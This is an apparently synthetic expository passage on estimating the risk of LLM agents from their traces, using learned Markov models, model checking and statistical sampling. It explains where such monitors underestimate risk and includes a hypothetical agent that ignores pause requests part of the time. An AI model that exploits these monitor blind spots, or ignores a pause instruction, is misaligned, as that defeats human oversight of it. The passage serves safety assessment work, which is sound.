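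To merge the two Edit nodes, the program redirects the step into the second so that it leads back to the first, which turns a branch into a loop. It then adds the counts from the second node and its descendants to the first node and its matching descendants. The program works down from the root, comparing each new node with the states it has already accepted. If a node is compatible with none of them, it becomes a new state. Finally, the program divides each state's counts by their total to get probabilities.

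In this example, the program ends up with the original four states, so the model doesn't capture the recklessness. The computed risk from the start of a run is still correct, at 10.9%, because the merged counts average over first and later edits in the right proportions. But the model also gives 10.9% for an agent that has just gone back to editing after a failed test, when the true risk is 18.2%. This error wouldn't affect an assessment of whole runs, but a monitor that reads the risk from the current state would underestimate it when it is greatest.

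With 10,000 runs, the right-hand side falls to 0.033, and the test keeps the two Edit nodes separate. Rarer harms make the test impractical, since it would need more than 13 million runs to distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk.

In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) treat two nodes as compatible unless there is evidence against it. A node with no recorded continuations therefore passes the test automatically, so missing data makes the model simpler, and the finished model doesn't show where this happened. A smaller ε also allows more merging. Mao and colleagues try many values of ε and keep the model with the best *Bayesian information criterion*, a score that favors models that make the data likely and penalizes large ones. The score doesn't measure whether a distinction between nodes matters for safety.

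### Convergence and AALERGIA

*Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains a gap in the original proof that ALERGIA's merging finds the right chain given enough traces. However many traces an analyst collects, the nodes near the ends of the branches have only a few runs each. The Hoeffding test can never find a difference at these nodes, so some of the tests are always unreliable.

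Their own version, AALERGIA, compares the probabilities of whole continuations from the two nodes. It always takes these probabilities from the original tree, where they are plain frequencies in the data. The two nodes are compatible if no continuation differs in probability by more than I(n₁) + I(n₂), where I(n) = √(6α · ln(n) / n) and α is a tuning parameter unrelated to smoothing. For any α above 1, Mao and colleagues proved that with enough traces the algorithm finds the correct states and transitions, up to differences that no observation could reveal. The transition probabilities and the probability of every LTL formula then converge to their true values.

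The result does not extend to PCTL, where an arbitrarily small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the answer. In the coding agent's true chain, a test sends the agent back to Edit with probability exactly 0.5, and the formula F (test & P>=0.5 [ X edit ]) has probability 0.98. If that transition is estimated at 0.499, no state satisfies the inner condition, and the computed probability drops to zero. Simple reachability queries avoid this problem because they have no inner threshold.

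Mao and colleagues also tested how quickly the learned chains improve with more data. They simulated a ring of seven processes that pass tokens until only one token is left, and measured the distance between the true and learned distributions of the time this takes, from 0 (identical) to 1. After 320 recorded steps, the distance was 0.54 when the learner was given the value held by every process, and 0.12 when it was given only the number of tokens. After 10,000 steps, both distances were below 0.04. A coarse abstraction can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, as long as it keeps the information relevant to the query.

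### Learning an MDP

The merging algorithms above produce Markov chains. IOALERGIA, from the 2012 paper by Mao and colleagues, extends them to MDPs. It learns from traces that alternate between inputs (the actions) and outputs (the labels of the resulting states). Its compatibility test compares the outcomes of each action separately, so the algorithm merges two nodes only if every action has similar outcomes in both. For an agent, the inputs could be tool calls and the outputs what the tools return.

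Mao and colleagues tested IOALERGIA on a simulated slot machine with three reels and five symbols, in which the player chooses which reel to spin next. The true model has between 437 and 1,727 states, depending on the number of spins. IOALERGIA recovered all of them, using about 23,000 recorded games for the smallest machine and 72,000 for the largest. The maximum and minimum probabilities of each prize approached the true values as the data grew. This was a favorable test, though, because each state's label contained the symbols on all three reels and the number of spins so far, which largely distinguished the states from one another.

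They then changed the machine so that the label hid something. The second reel now had two kinds of bar, which looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels. IOALERGIA could not find the extra states, and its models had about as many states as before. The overall chances of each prize remained good approximations. The chances from particular situations did not:

| Bars already showing | True probability of a third bar on the next spin | Learned, over four machines |
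|---|---|---|
| Reels 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Reels 1 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Reels 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.08–0.09 |

On three of the four machines, the learned model ranked the 4% situation above the 30% situation with bars on reels 1 and 2. As with the reckless coding agent, the average over whole runs was accurate, but the risk in the middle of a run was wrong. It is not clear that more data would help here, because the two kinds of bar violate an assumption of IOALERGIA. It assumes that the system is *deterministic* in the special sense that the current state, the action and the next label together determine the next state.

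### Learning by querying the system

ALERGIA and its descendants learn from whatever traces they are given, whereas an *active* learner chooses which runs to record next. The best-known active method is L\*, which Dana Angluin developed in 1987 for deterministic automata. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to MDPs.

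The learner keeps a table. Each row is a sequence of inputs and outputs that leads to some state, each column is a series of further inputs to try from there, and each cell holds the counts of the outputs that followed. Rows with the same last output and statistically similar cells represent the same state. If a sequence matches no existing state, the learner adds a row for it. If two rows look alike but their successors differ, it adds a column that separates them. It then builds an MDP from the table and tests it against the real system, looking for outputs that the MDP rules out and for output frequencies that don't fit the MDP's probabilities. It also directs new runs toward sequences it has seldom observed.

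When the learner has too few observations of an action in some state, it makes that action lead to a special state called *chaos*. This keeps the gap in the data visible in the model, whereas ALERGIA would hide it by merging states. An analyst could count chaos as harm, so missing data would raise the computed risk instead of lowering it.

Tappler and colleagues compared their L*-based method with IOALERGIA on about the same amount of data. In one test, a simulated robot moved around a grid and could observe only the type of terrain under it, so many positions shared a label. The L*-based method found all 72 states of the true model, while IOALERGIA found 31. The best policy reaches the goal within 14 steps with probability 0.935. The L*-based model gave 0.940 and the IOALERGIA model gave 0.021. If the goal had been a forbidden area, an analyst using the IOALERGIA model would have estimated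 the worst-case risk of entering it at about 2% instead of 93.5%.

Active learning can also miss states that are hard to reach. In a protocol by which two processes try to agree on a coin toss, the L*-based learner found 163 of the true model's 272 states for this reason. The true maximum probability that one process ends on heads and the other on tails was 10.7%, but it was zero in both learned models.

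### Hidden states and Baum–Welch

Another approach, the *Baum–Welch* algorithm, can be used when labels do not reveal the state. It comes from work on hidden Markov models, in which an observer sees only signals that depend on the underlying state. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to Markov chains and MDPs for model checking.

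The user fixes the number of states and supplies a first guess at the probabilities. For every step of every trace, the program uses the current guess to calculate the probability that the system was in each hidden state, given the whole trace. It then uses these probabilities as fractional counts. If a step started from state A with probability 0.7 and from state B with probability 0.3, the program adds 0.7 to A's count and 0.3 to B's. The new estimate for each transition is its expected count divided by the expected number of visits to its starting state, which is the frequency estimate with fractional counts. The program repeats these steps until the likelihood of the data stops improving.

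A transition with probability zero in the first guess adds nothing to the fractional counts, so its probability stays at zero. Bacci and colleagues point out that a new observation that is impossible under the current model remains impossible under the next one. If the first guess omits a route to harm, the learned model will omit it too, even if the harm later appears in the traces.

The number of states matters as well. On a small chain with 10,000 training sequences, Baum–Welch with seven states came much closer to the true distribution than ALERGIA with seven. With 13 states Baum–Welch fitted chance patterns in the training data, and ALERGIA did better. Bacci and colleagues also added a sampling rule that favors actions the data has neglected, and tried the result on another of Tappler's grids. The table gives the highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy:

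| | True model | L*-based | Baum–Welch, active | IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | – | 391,530 | 1,200 | 387,746 |
| States | 35 | 35 | 19 | 21 |
| Goal within 11 steps | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.231 |
| Within 14 steps, avoiding grass | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.466 | 0.158 |
| Within 16 steps, avoiding sand | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.806 | 0.180 |

Baum–Welch used about 0.3% as many runs as the other two and was still more accurate than IOALERGIA on all three queries. But its errors of up to 0.18 would be too large for most safety decisions. They include both overestimates and underestimates, so an analyst couldn't treat the result as a cautious bound.

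### Whether an LLM agent fits the assumptions

*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) lists AALERGIA's assumptions: a Markov chain can model the system, the traces are independent, and the length of a trace does not depend on the states in it. The convergence proof also requires determinism. An LLM agent only partly meets these conditions.

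Determinism holds if the state is the full text of the agent's context, because each new observation then fixes the next text. It fails for a label like Edit, which looks the same whether or not the agent has misread its instructions. However, Mao and colleagues proved that for AALERGIA, the probabilities of step-bounded LTL properties converge even when the source chain is not deterministic. Many agents have a step limit, so the probability of "harm within 50 steps" may be all an analyst needs. But the guarantee applies to runs from the start and assumes an unlimited supply of traces, and the slot machine example shows how wrong a model can be from the middle of a run.

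Traces are not independent when runs share something that changes, such as a memory file or a code repository that earlier runs have edited. They can also be dependent when many of them come from the same few tasks. The effect may be modest in ordinary logs. Cho and colleagues found that dependence raised the number of traces needed to find all transitions by about 11% on average.

A log can safely end when the agent enters a recognizable final state such as Done or Harm, but it should not end because a user saw something worrying and stopped the agent. The log would then lack the endings that matter most.

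For an MDP, IOALERGIA requires continued sampling of every action. Mao and colleagues chose actions uniformly at random. A deployed agent picks its own tools and may almost never use some of them in some states, so its logs contain little evidence of what would happen if it did. The worst case over all policies depends largely on those rarely used actions.

L*-based learning avoids this by choosing the inputs itself, but it must be able to reset the system to its starting state and run it step by step. A developer can do this in a sandbox with simulated tools, but resetting is usually impossible on a live website or with real customers. L*-based learning can also require many runs. At one minute each, the 391,530 runs used to learn the 35-state grid would take about nine continuous months, though a developer could run many copies in parallel.

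### State merging on real agent traces

Researchers have begun to apply these algorithms to LLM agents. In *ATLAS* (2026), Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues studied HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run, and used a language model to sort each command and its output into categories, such as "found an exploitable permission". They then used ALERGIA, as implemented in the open-source library AALpy, to learn one Markov chain per machine. A recent extension of AALpy, described in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), lets users define their own compatibility tests.

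The chains make the agent's habits easy to see. On one machine, after the agent discovered that it could run any command as administrator, it used this ability immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also turned the chains into hints for a much smaller language model. Without hints, that model gained administrator rights in 3 of 60 attempts. It succeeded in 17 of 60 with the best of four kinds of hint and in 1 of 60 with the worst. The chains therefore contain useful information about what works, although the experiment did not test whether their probabilities are right.

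Twenty runs are far too few for a risk estimate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also present ALERGIA as a way to recover hidden states that depend on the agent's history, which distinguishes it from counting, but twenty runs are too few for that as well. With ε = 0.05, the Hoeffding test separates a node that 20 runs pass through from one that 10 pass through only if the share of runs taking some next step differs by at least 73 percentage points. Nearly all nodes with the same label and similar-looking futures will therefore merge, even if the agent's history affects its behavior.

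Cho and colleagues ran ALERGIA on larger collections, their twelve datasets, to compare it with their own method, which has one state per activity. ALERGIA produced between one and six times as many states. On customer-service tasks for a telecom company, for example, it produced 75 states and their method produced 43. Some of the extra states may reflect a real influence of history on what the agent does next. But with the same kinds of features, the simpler machines were better at predicting which runs would fail. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of observations in each state.

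## What the learned model is asked

The meaning of a query depends on the type of model. A DTMC gives one probability, which averages over the choices the agent made in its traces. An MDP does not assign probabilities to those choices, so the model checker returns the lowest or highest probability over all policies. The two answers can differ widely for an agent that usually picks a safe tool and occasionally picks a dangerous one.

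### An average or a range

Suppose the coding agent can change code with an edit tool, which leads to Harm 1% of the time, or with a shell, which can run any command and leads to Harm 10% of the time. In the traces, the agent uses the shell for one edit in nine. Its average risk per edit is 8/9 · 0.01 + 1/9 · 0.10 = 0.02, the same 2% as before.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the general formula for turning an MDP and a randomizing policy into a DTMC:

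P(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. A program that counts transitions without recording the tools does this averaging automatically, and the finished chain doesn't show that there were two tools.

If the analyst keeps the tools apart, Edit has two rows in the table. For the highest probability of ever reaching Harm, the equation for Edit takes the larger of two values:

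x = max(0.01 + 0.99 · y, 0.10 + 0.90 · y), with y = 0.5 · x as before

The shell always gives the larger value here, so x = 0.10 + 0.45 · x, and x is about 0.182. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives about 0.020.

| How the agent picks its tool | Ever reaches Harm | Finishes without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always the edit tool | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| The shell one time in nine | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| Always the shell | 18.2% | 81.8% |

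Both extremes come from policies that use the same tool every time. Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that, for queries of this kind, policies that pick one fixed action in each state are enough to reach the minimum and the maximum. Every policy's risk therefore lies between 2.0% and 18.2%, even if the policy picks tools at random or considers the whole history of the run.

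The MDP's range holds however the agent picks its tools, whereas the DTMC's figure of 3.9% is correct only if the agent uses the shell with probability 1/9 at every edit, regardless of what happened before. The reckless agent from the merging example, whose risk per edit rose from 2% to 10% after a failed test, would behave that way if it used the shell for one edit in nine at first and for every edit after a failed test. Its true risk after a failed test was 18.2%. The merged chain underestimated this risk, but the MDP's range includes it as the maximum.

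Volk and colleagues note that the standard queries require a bound to hold either for every policy or for at least one. A safety requirement must hold for every policy, because proving that some policy is safe doesn't show that the agent follows it. A cautious safety query therefore uses the maximum probability of failure, Pmax=? [ F harm ].

The maximum risk over all policies can be much higher than the agent's own risk. In one of Gross and Spieker's tests, an agent moved around a grid with two moving obstacles. Under its trained policy, it collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. Over all policies in the same MDP, the maximum probability was 1.0. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) analyzes a model of intensive-care treatment in both ways, first bounding the outcomes over all policies and then checking the Markov chain of a single treatment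 policy.

In a learned MDP, the maximum can also be too low, because the actions are usually whole tools. The 10% for the shell is an average over the commands that this agent wrote. If a malicious web page persuaded the agent to write a destructive command, the risk could far exceed 18.2%, even though the model allows for constant use of the shell. The analyst could split the shell into several actions, such as "read a file" and "delete a file", so that the maximum covers the choice between them. But if deleting files nearly always does harm, the maximum would then be close to 100% for every agent with access to a shell, however careful.

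### AgentGuard

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that learns an MDP and queries it while the agent is working, an approach Koohestani calls Dynamic Probabilistic Assurance. Koohestani argues that a proof made before deployment can become invalid as the agent adapts and its environment changes, so the model and the check should both be updated continuously.

The developer writes a configuration file that lists the states, the actions and the properties to check, then adds a logging call to the agent's code. Whenever the agent uses a tool, this call records the action and the states before and after it. A background process takes these events from a queue and updates the transition frequencies. It periodically translates the MDP into PRISM's modeling language and runs Storm on it. The program prints the results and can call a function supplied by the developer when a value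 crosses a threshold, for example to alert a person or stop the agent.

Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. RepairAgent has 14 tools and already follows a simple state machine, with stages for understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. AgentGuard can use these stages as its states, along with two final states for success and failure. A learned model might show whether the agent is likely to search aimlessly or repeat failed fixes, which the state machine doesn't show because it only restricts what the agent may do at each stage.

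The paper proposes three queries for this agent:

- The maximum probability of success, as a forecast of whether the agent will fix the bug.
- The minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes, as an estimate of time and cost.
- The maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix.

The paper contains no quantitative evaluation and does not report the number of runs, compare predicted with actual success rates, or count useful or false alarms. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and warns that repeatedly checking the entire model could become slow for complex agents. The example therefore shows that the parts can work together, but does not establish whether the numbers would help anyone supervise RepairAgent.

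### Best-case answers

The maximum probability of success over policies is the probability that the agent would succeed if it always made the best choice. It doesn't predict how often the agent that produced the traces will succeed, because it ignores how often that agent makes each choice. In Koohestani's example of what the model might show, RepairAgent searches the code base 75% of the time after forming a hypothesis and looks for similar API calls the other 25%. The maximum would ignore these percentages. In the coding example, the maximum is 98.0%, and it would stay the same if the agent began using the shell for every edit, even though the agent's actual success rate would fall to 81.8%.

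The minimum expected number of cycles has the same weakness. Suppose an agent could write a correct fix in any cycle but does so in only one out of 20 and searches again in the rest. It needs 20 cycles on average, but the minimum is one. Koohestani suggests that a very high value would point to a loop. The minimum can detect a loop that the agent cannot leave, but it stays low when the agent could leave and keeps choosing to repeat itself.

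The third query does cover the worst case, but it can be useless for a different reason. If the agent can always search again, some policy searches forever, so the maximum probability of never writing a fix is 100%, even if the agent in fact always writes one promptly. A DTMC is the better model for questions about what this agent is likely to do. AgentGuard's log already has the data to build one, because it records how often the agent chose each action in each state.

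A dashboard that lists the best value for each goal can also mislead, because there may be no single policy that achieves them all. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the policy that wins most often picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, while a policy aimed at picking them does so with probability 0.91.

TriCEGAR, which replaces AgentGuard's hand-written states with learned ones, has built-in queries for the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Both are best-case values, and they largely duplicate each other. If every run ends in success or failure, the policy that minimizes failure also maximizes success, and the two values add up to one, as the 2.0% and 98.0% do in the coding example.

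Koohestani and colleagues suggest a warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3%, such a monitor would give no warning about the coding agent, because the minimum is 2.0%, even though the agent's actual risk is 3.9% and could be as high as 18.2%. A warning is strong evidence because every choice of tools in the model then carries more risk than the threshold. Without a warning, at least one choice keeps the risk in the model at or below the threshold, but the agent may not make that choice.

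Koohestani and colleagues correctly describe the minimum and maximum as envelopes over the possible tool-selection strategies. They also describe them as usable as "conservative risk indicators", but the two values they compute are both best cases. The conservative values would be the maximum probability of failure and the minimum probability of success, which Storm can compute just as easily with a different query. If some policy can keep the agent running forever without finishing, the minimum probability of success is zero, and the analyst has to rely on the maximum probability of failure.

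### Deadlines that can recur

Many safety rules include a deadline, such as "when the light turns yellow, stop within ten seconds". Their general form is G (trigger ⇒ F<=K response), which means that whenever the trigger occurs, the response must follow within K steps. The formula puts "eventually" directly inside "always", which PCTL does not allow. Wang and colleagues solve this in ProbGuard by combining the learned chain with a *monitor automaton*, a small machine that tracks the deadline.

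The monitor starts idle. When the trigger occurs, it counts down from K by one at each step. If the response comes in time, the monitor becomes idle again. Otherwise it enters a violation state and stays there. In the combined model, called a *product*, each state is a pair of one chain state and one monitor state. At each step, the chain moves according to its learned probabilities, and the monitor then updates according to its fixed rules. The deadline rule is now an ordinary safety requirement, and the query P=? [ G !violation ] gives the probability that the agent never misses a deadline.

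Suppose a user can tell an agent to pause, and the agent must do so within three steps. In the learned chain, an agent that has been told to pause does so with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise keeps working. It is certain to pause eventually, so an "eventually" query returns 100% and says nothing about the deadline. In the product, the risk depends on the countdown:

| Steps left | Probability of missing the deadline |
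|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 1 | 40% |

A PCTL query can give the 6.4% probability that the agent misses the deadline after a single pause request. If the user tells the agent to pause ten times during a run, the probability that it misses at least one deadline is 1 − 0.936¹⁰, or about 48%.

The product adds a clock to the model but no evidence about how the agent behaves as the deadline approaches. The 0.6 is an average over all the steps at which the agent had been told to pause. A real agent might finish its current command first and then pause almost immediately, or it might become less likely to pause the longer it has ignored the request. To capture this, the analyst would have to count transitions separately for each value of the countdown, which requires more traces.

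Wang and colleagues applied the construction to traffic laws in a driving simulator, where each step lasts a tenth of a second. A car has 100 steps to stop at a yellow light and two steps to stop when it is critically close to a red one. The published transition rules for the monitor are slightly too lenient, because a response at step K + 1 still cancels the countdown for a K-step deadline. The extra step hardly matters when the deadline is 100 steps, but it extends a two-step deadline to three.

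### Success within a step budget

Developers often limit how many steps an agent may take, and they need to know how the limit affects its success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a standard formula for Markov chains to answer this. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the states in which the agent is still working, R the column of probabilities of moving from each of those states directly to success, and e a row with a one for the starting state and zeros elsewhere. The probability of success within d steps is

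R(d) = e · (I − Q^d) · (I − Q)⁻¹ · R

where I is the identity matrix. The formula comes from adding up the ways to succeed. A run that succeeds at step t + 1 spends t steps among the working states and then exits, which has probability e · Q^t · R. Summing over t from 0 to d − 1 gives a geometric series of matrices, and the formula is its closed form. As d grows, Q^d shrinks to zero, which leaves the probability of ever succeeding, e · (I − Q)⁻¹ · R. For a DTMC, PRISM's step-bounded query P=? [ F<=d done ] returns the same number as R(d).

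The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ has a useful meaning of its own. Its entries are the average numbers of visits to each working state before the run ends. The coding agent, starting in Edit, makes 1.96 visits to Edit and 1.92 to Test. Each test leads to Done with probability 0.5, so the probability of ever succeeding is 1.92 · 0.5, or 96.1% before rounding. With a budget it is lower:

| Step budget d | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | No limit |
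|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success R(d) | 49.0% | 73.0% | 84.8% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Raising the step limit from two to four adds 24 percentage points, but removing a limit of ten adds less than three. A developer can calculate this from the fitted chain without running the agent again at each limit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested such curves by fitting chains to half of its synthetic traces and comparing their predictions with the other half. The largest gap at any step limit was 5.3 percentage points. Markov chains generated the traces, so the test shows that the fitting works when the Markov assumption holds.

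The budget can also be in money or tokens. Storm can compute the probability of reaching a goal before a running total exceeds a limit, such as five dollars in model fees. In an MDP, the best and worst policies for such a query may depend on how much of the budget is left as well as the current state.

The same model connects two common benchmark scores. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, then

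pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

For the coding agent with no step limit, pass@5 is above 99.9999% and pass^5 is about 82%. Every run that doesn't succeed ends in harm, so the remaining 18% is the probability that at least one of the five attempts does harm. pass@5 leaves this out because it counts only the best attempt. That is reasonable when failed attempts can be thrown away, as with code that nobody has run, but not when a failed attempt does damage that a later success doesn't undo, such as deleting a directory.

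### When the environment is specified

In the models so far, both the agent's choices and their consequences are learned from traces. When the environment can be written as an MDP, only the agent's choices are unknown, and a program can find them by querying the agent in each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with small open language models of up to about seven billion parameters.

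The program starts in the MDP's initial state, describes that state to the language model in a prompt, and reads an action from the reply. It then looks up the possible next states in the MDP and repeats the process for each new one. This produces a DTMC containing every state the agent's choices can lead to, from which Storm computes the risk. The DTMC includes rare slips that sampled runs would miss, with their correct probabilities.

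One of the three tasks was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, had a risk of exactly zero, but only because it never got near the goal. Its chain contained only four states, while a policy that can reach the goal, six moves from the start, must pass through at least seven positions.

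The result covers the language model, its prompt, and the code that reads its replies, so changing the prompt requires a new check. The method also requires that the language model see only the current state, not earlier steps. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always produced the same reply. An agent that samples its replies can act differently in the same state, and ignoring this can greatly change the computed probability. In a climbing game, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of zero when they kept only the policy's most likely action in each state, and one when they included every action the policy might take.

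Where the language model's probabilities are accessible, a program can read them directly instead of counting samples. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a DTMC whose states are pieces of generated text and whose transitions are the probabilities of the next token. To keep the DTMC small, the method follows only the most likely tokens, for example until they account for 90% of the probability or there are three of them. All other continuations go to a single final state. If the followed tokens account for exactly 90% of the probability at each step, the DTMC covers only about 35% of it after ten tokens. A result of zero probability for some kind of harmful text then applies only to that 35%. Counting the final state as harmful too gives an upper bound on the risk.

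More capable language models can now write policies that are easier to check. In Gross's 2026 experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro received a specified MDP and wrote all the weights of a small neural network to act in it. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first version of the network achieved the best probability that any policy could. The models also produced networks that met a more complex requirement for a fuel reserve in all six runs. In one of these, a round of corrections brought the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but broke the safety requirement. Storm detected the violation, and the language model repaired it after one round of feedback. The remaining disagreements evidently included states that mattered for safety, which an agreement score averaged over states would not have shown.

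These checks are possible because the rules of a grid or a taxi simulation are known. Dantas and colleagues also describe systems that specify the model in advance and treat the language model's choices as arbitrary, so they don't have to learn its behavior. But a coding agent's shell commands act on a real computer, and its web requests go to sites that other people control. Nobody can write down the probabilities of the outcomes in advance, so an analyst who wants them has to estimate them from runs.

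## Estimating risk from sampled runs without a model

A tester can also answer a safety question directly from recorded runs. In *statistical model checking* (SMC), the tester runs the agent n times, checks the property on each trace, and reports the share of traces that violate it, with a confidence bound. If 12 of 300 runs of the coding agent end in Harm, the estimated risk is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1% to 6.9%.

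Computer scientists developed SMC for specified models that were too large to solve, and used a simulator to produce the runs. An AI agent produces the runs itself. The tester needs no state abstraction, and the agent's behavior need not have the Markov property, because a run either breaks the rule or doesn't, however the agent's memory works. The tester does need independent runs under deployment conditions and a way to judge whether each trace breaks the rule. If both requirements are met, the estimate has only sampling error, so a learned model is worth building only if it offers something more than this estimate.

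### The number of runs

Let p be the true probability of a violation and p̂ the share observed in n runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, start from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

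n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The estimate has a PAC guarantee, meaning that it is within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs needed.

A tester who sees no violations can use a simpler argument. An agent with risk p completes n runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. If this probability is below 5%, the tester can reject p with 95% confidence. The highest risk the tester cannot reject is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without a violation, the upper bound is just under 1%. The table compares the two calculations at 95% confidence.

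| ε | Runs to estimate any risk to within ±ε | Harmless runs to show that the risk is below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |

The zero-failure bound also better reflects the uncertainty left by the 30 harmless edits, for which counting gave a risk of zero. Those edits would come from about 15 runs, and 15 harmless runs give an upper bound of 18% on the risk.

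Okamoto's inequality covers the worst case, a probability of one half, and is somewhat loose even there. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and needs about 9,700 runs to guarantee a margin of 0.01, compared with 18,445 under Okamoto's inequality. They also warn that several popular textbook intervals, including Wald's and Wilson's, contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level for some values of p, and that many SMC tools use such methods.

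Running thousands of simulations is usually quick with simple programmed agents, but slow and expensive with a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes an SMC analysis of a simulated population, first with simple programmed members and then with a language model controlling one of them. Each analysis needed 20 simulations. The first analysis took about two seconds and the second took 8,917 seconds, or more than seven minutes per simulation. At that speed, 18,445 runs would take about three months, unless the tester ran many in parallel. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so the same test would cost at least $92,000.

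### Stopping early

Recomputing the confidence interval after each run and stopping when it looks good enough saves runs, but the interval's guarantee no longer holds. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance, and each further check adds another chance of a miss. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in most earlier work on SMC for MDPs, where it invalidates the proofs of correctness.

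Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* lets the tester decide after every run whether to stop. The tester picks two risks to compare, such as an acceptable 2% and an unacceptable 5%, and tracks the ratio of the results' probability under the second to their probability under the first. A harmful run multiplies this ratio by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and a harmless one by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the agent fails when the ratio reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. An agent that never does harm passes after 95 runs, and one that does harm every time fails after four.

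By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 220 runs on average if the risk is 2% and about 160 if it is 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs roughly 400. The coding agent's risk of 3.9% falls between the two values, so the test's error guarantees don't apply. The test would take about 260 runs on average and pass the agent almost a quarter of the time.

Bhardwaj applied Wald's test to *regression testing*, which checks whether an agent has become worse after a change. With four language models and three kinds of task, the test needed 22 runs per check instead of 100. Every agent passed every run, so the test always reached a pass in the fewest possible runs. The experiment therefore confirms that the test needs fewer runs when an agent hasn't become worse, but it can't show how reliably the test detects one that has.

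To estimate a risk instead of choosing between two values, a tester can use the Massart bound, which Chen's algorithm turns into a stopping rule. Sampling stops as soon as

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − p̂| − ⅔ε)²]

The expression in square brackets approximates p(1 − p), the variance of a single run's outcome, with a small allowance for error in p̂. At p̂ = ½ it is about one quarter, and the rule requires almost the same number of runs as Okamoto's. The variance is much smaller when p is near zero. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the rule stops after about 3,230 runs if 3.9% of them are harmful, and after 489 if none are. Budde and colleagues note that Chen's sequential methods appear to achieve their stated confidence in practice but lack a complete proof. Two-stage procedures have a complete proof. In these, the tester uses part of δ for a rough estimate, then uses that estimate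 to fix the number of further runs.

*Anytime-valid* methods are proven to hold whenever the tester stops. One can be built from an imaginary series of bets. A bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the risk is below u. Each run multiplies the money by 1 + λ(u − Z), where Z is 1 for a harmful run and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the risk is u or more, the bettor doesn't gain money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. A tester who sees it reach $20 can therefore stop and report a risk below u with 95% confidence. With u = 1% and λ = 1, this takes 302 harmless runs, only three more than when the number of runs is fixed in advance. But a single harmful run then wipes out 99% of the money, so practical methods average over many bet sizes.

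In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use such bets to decide when to stop testing an agent. They set Z to 1 only if a run contains a kind of failure that no earlier run contained, reasoning that developers can fix or plan for the kinds they know. They tried the method on about 5,000 real coding sessions. A language model had identified the failures in these sessions, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind.

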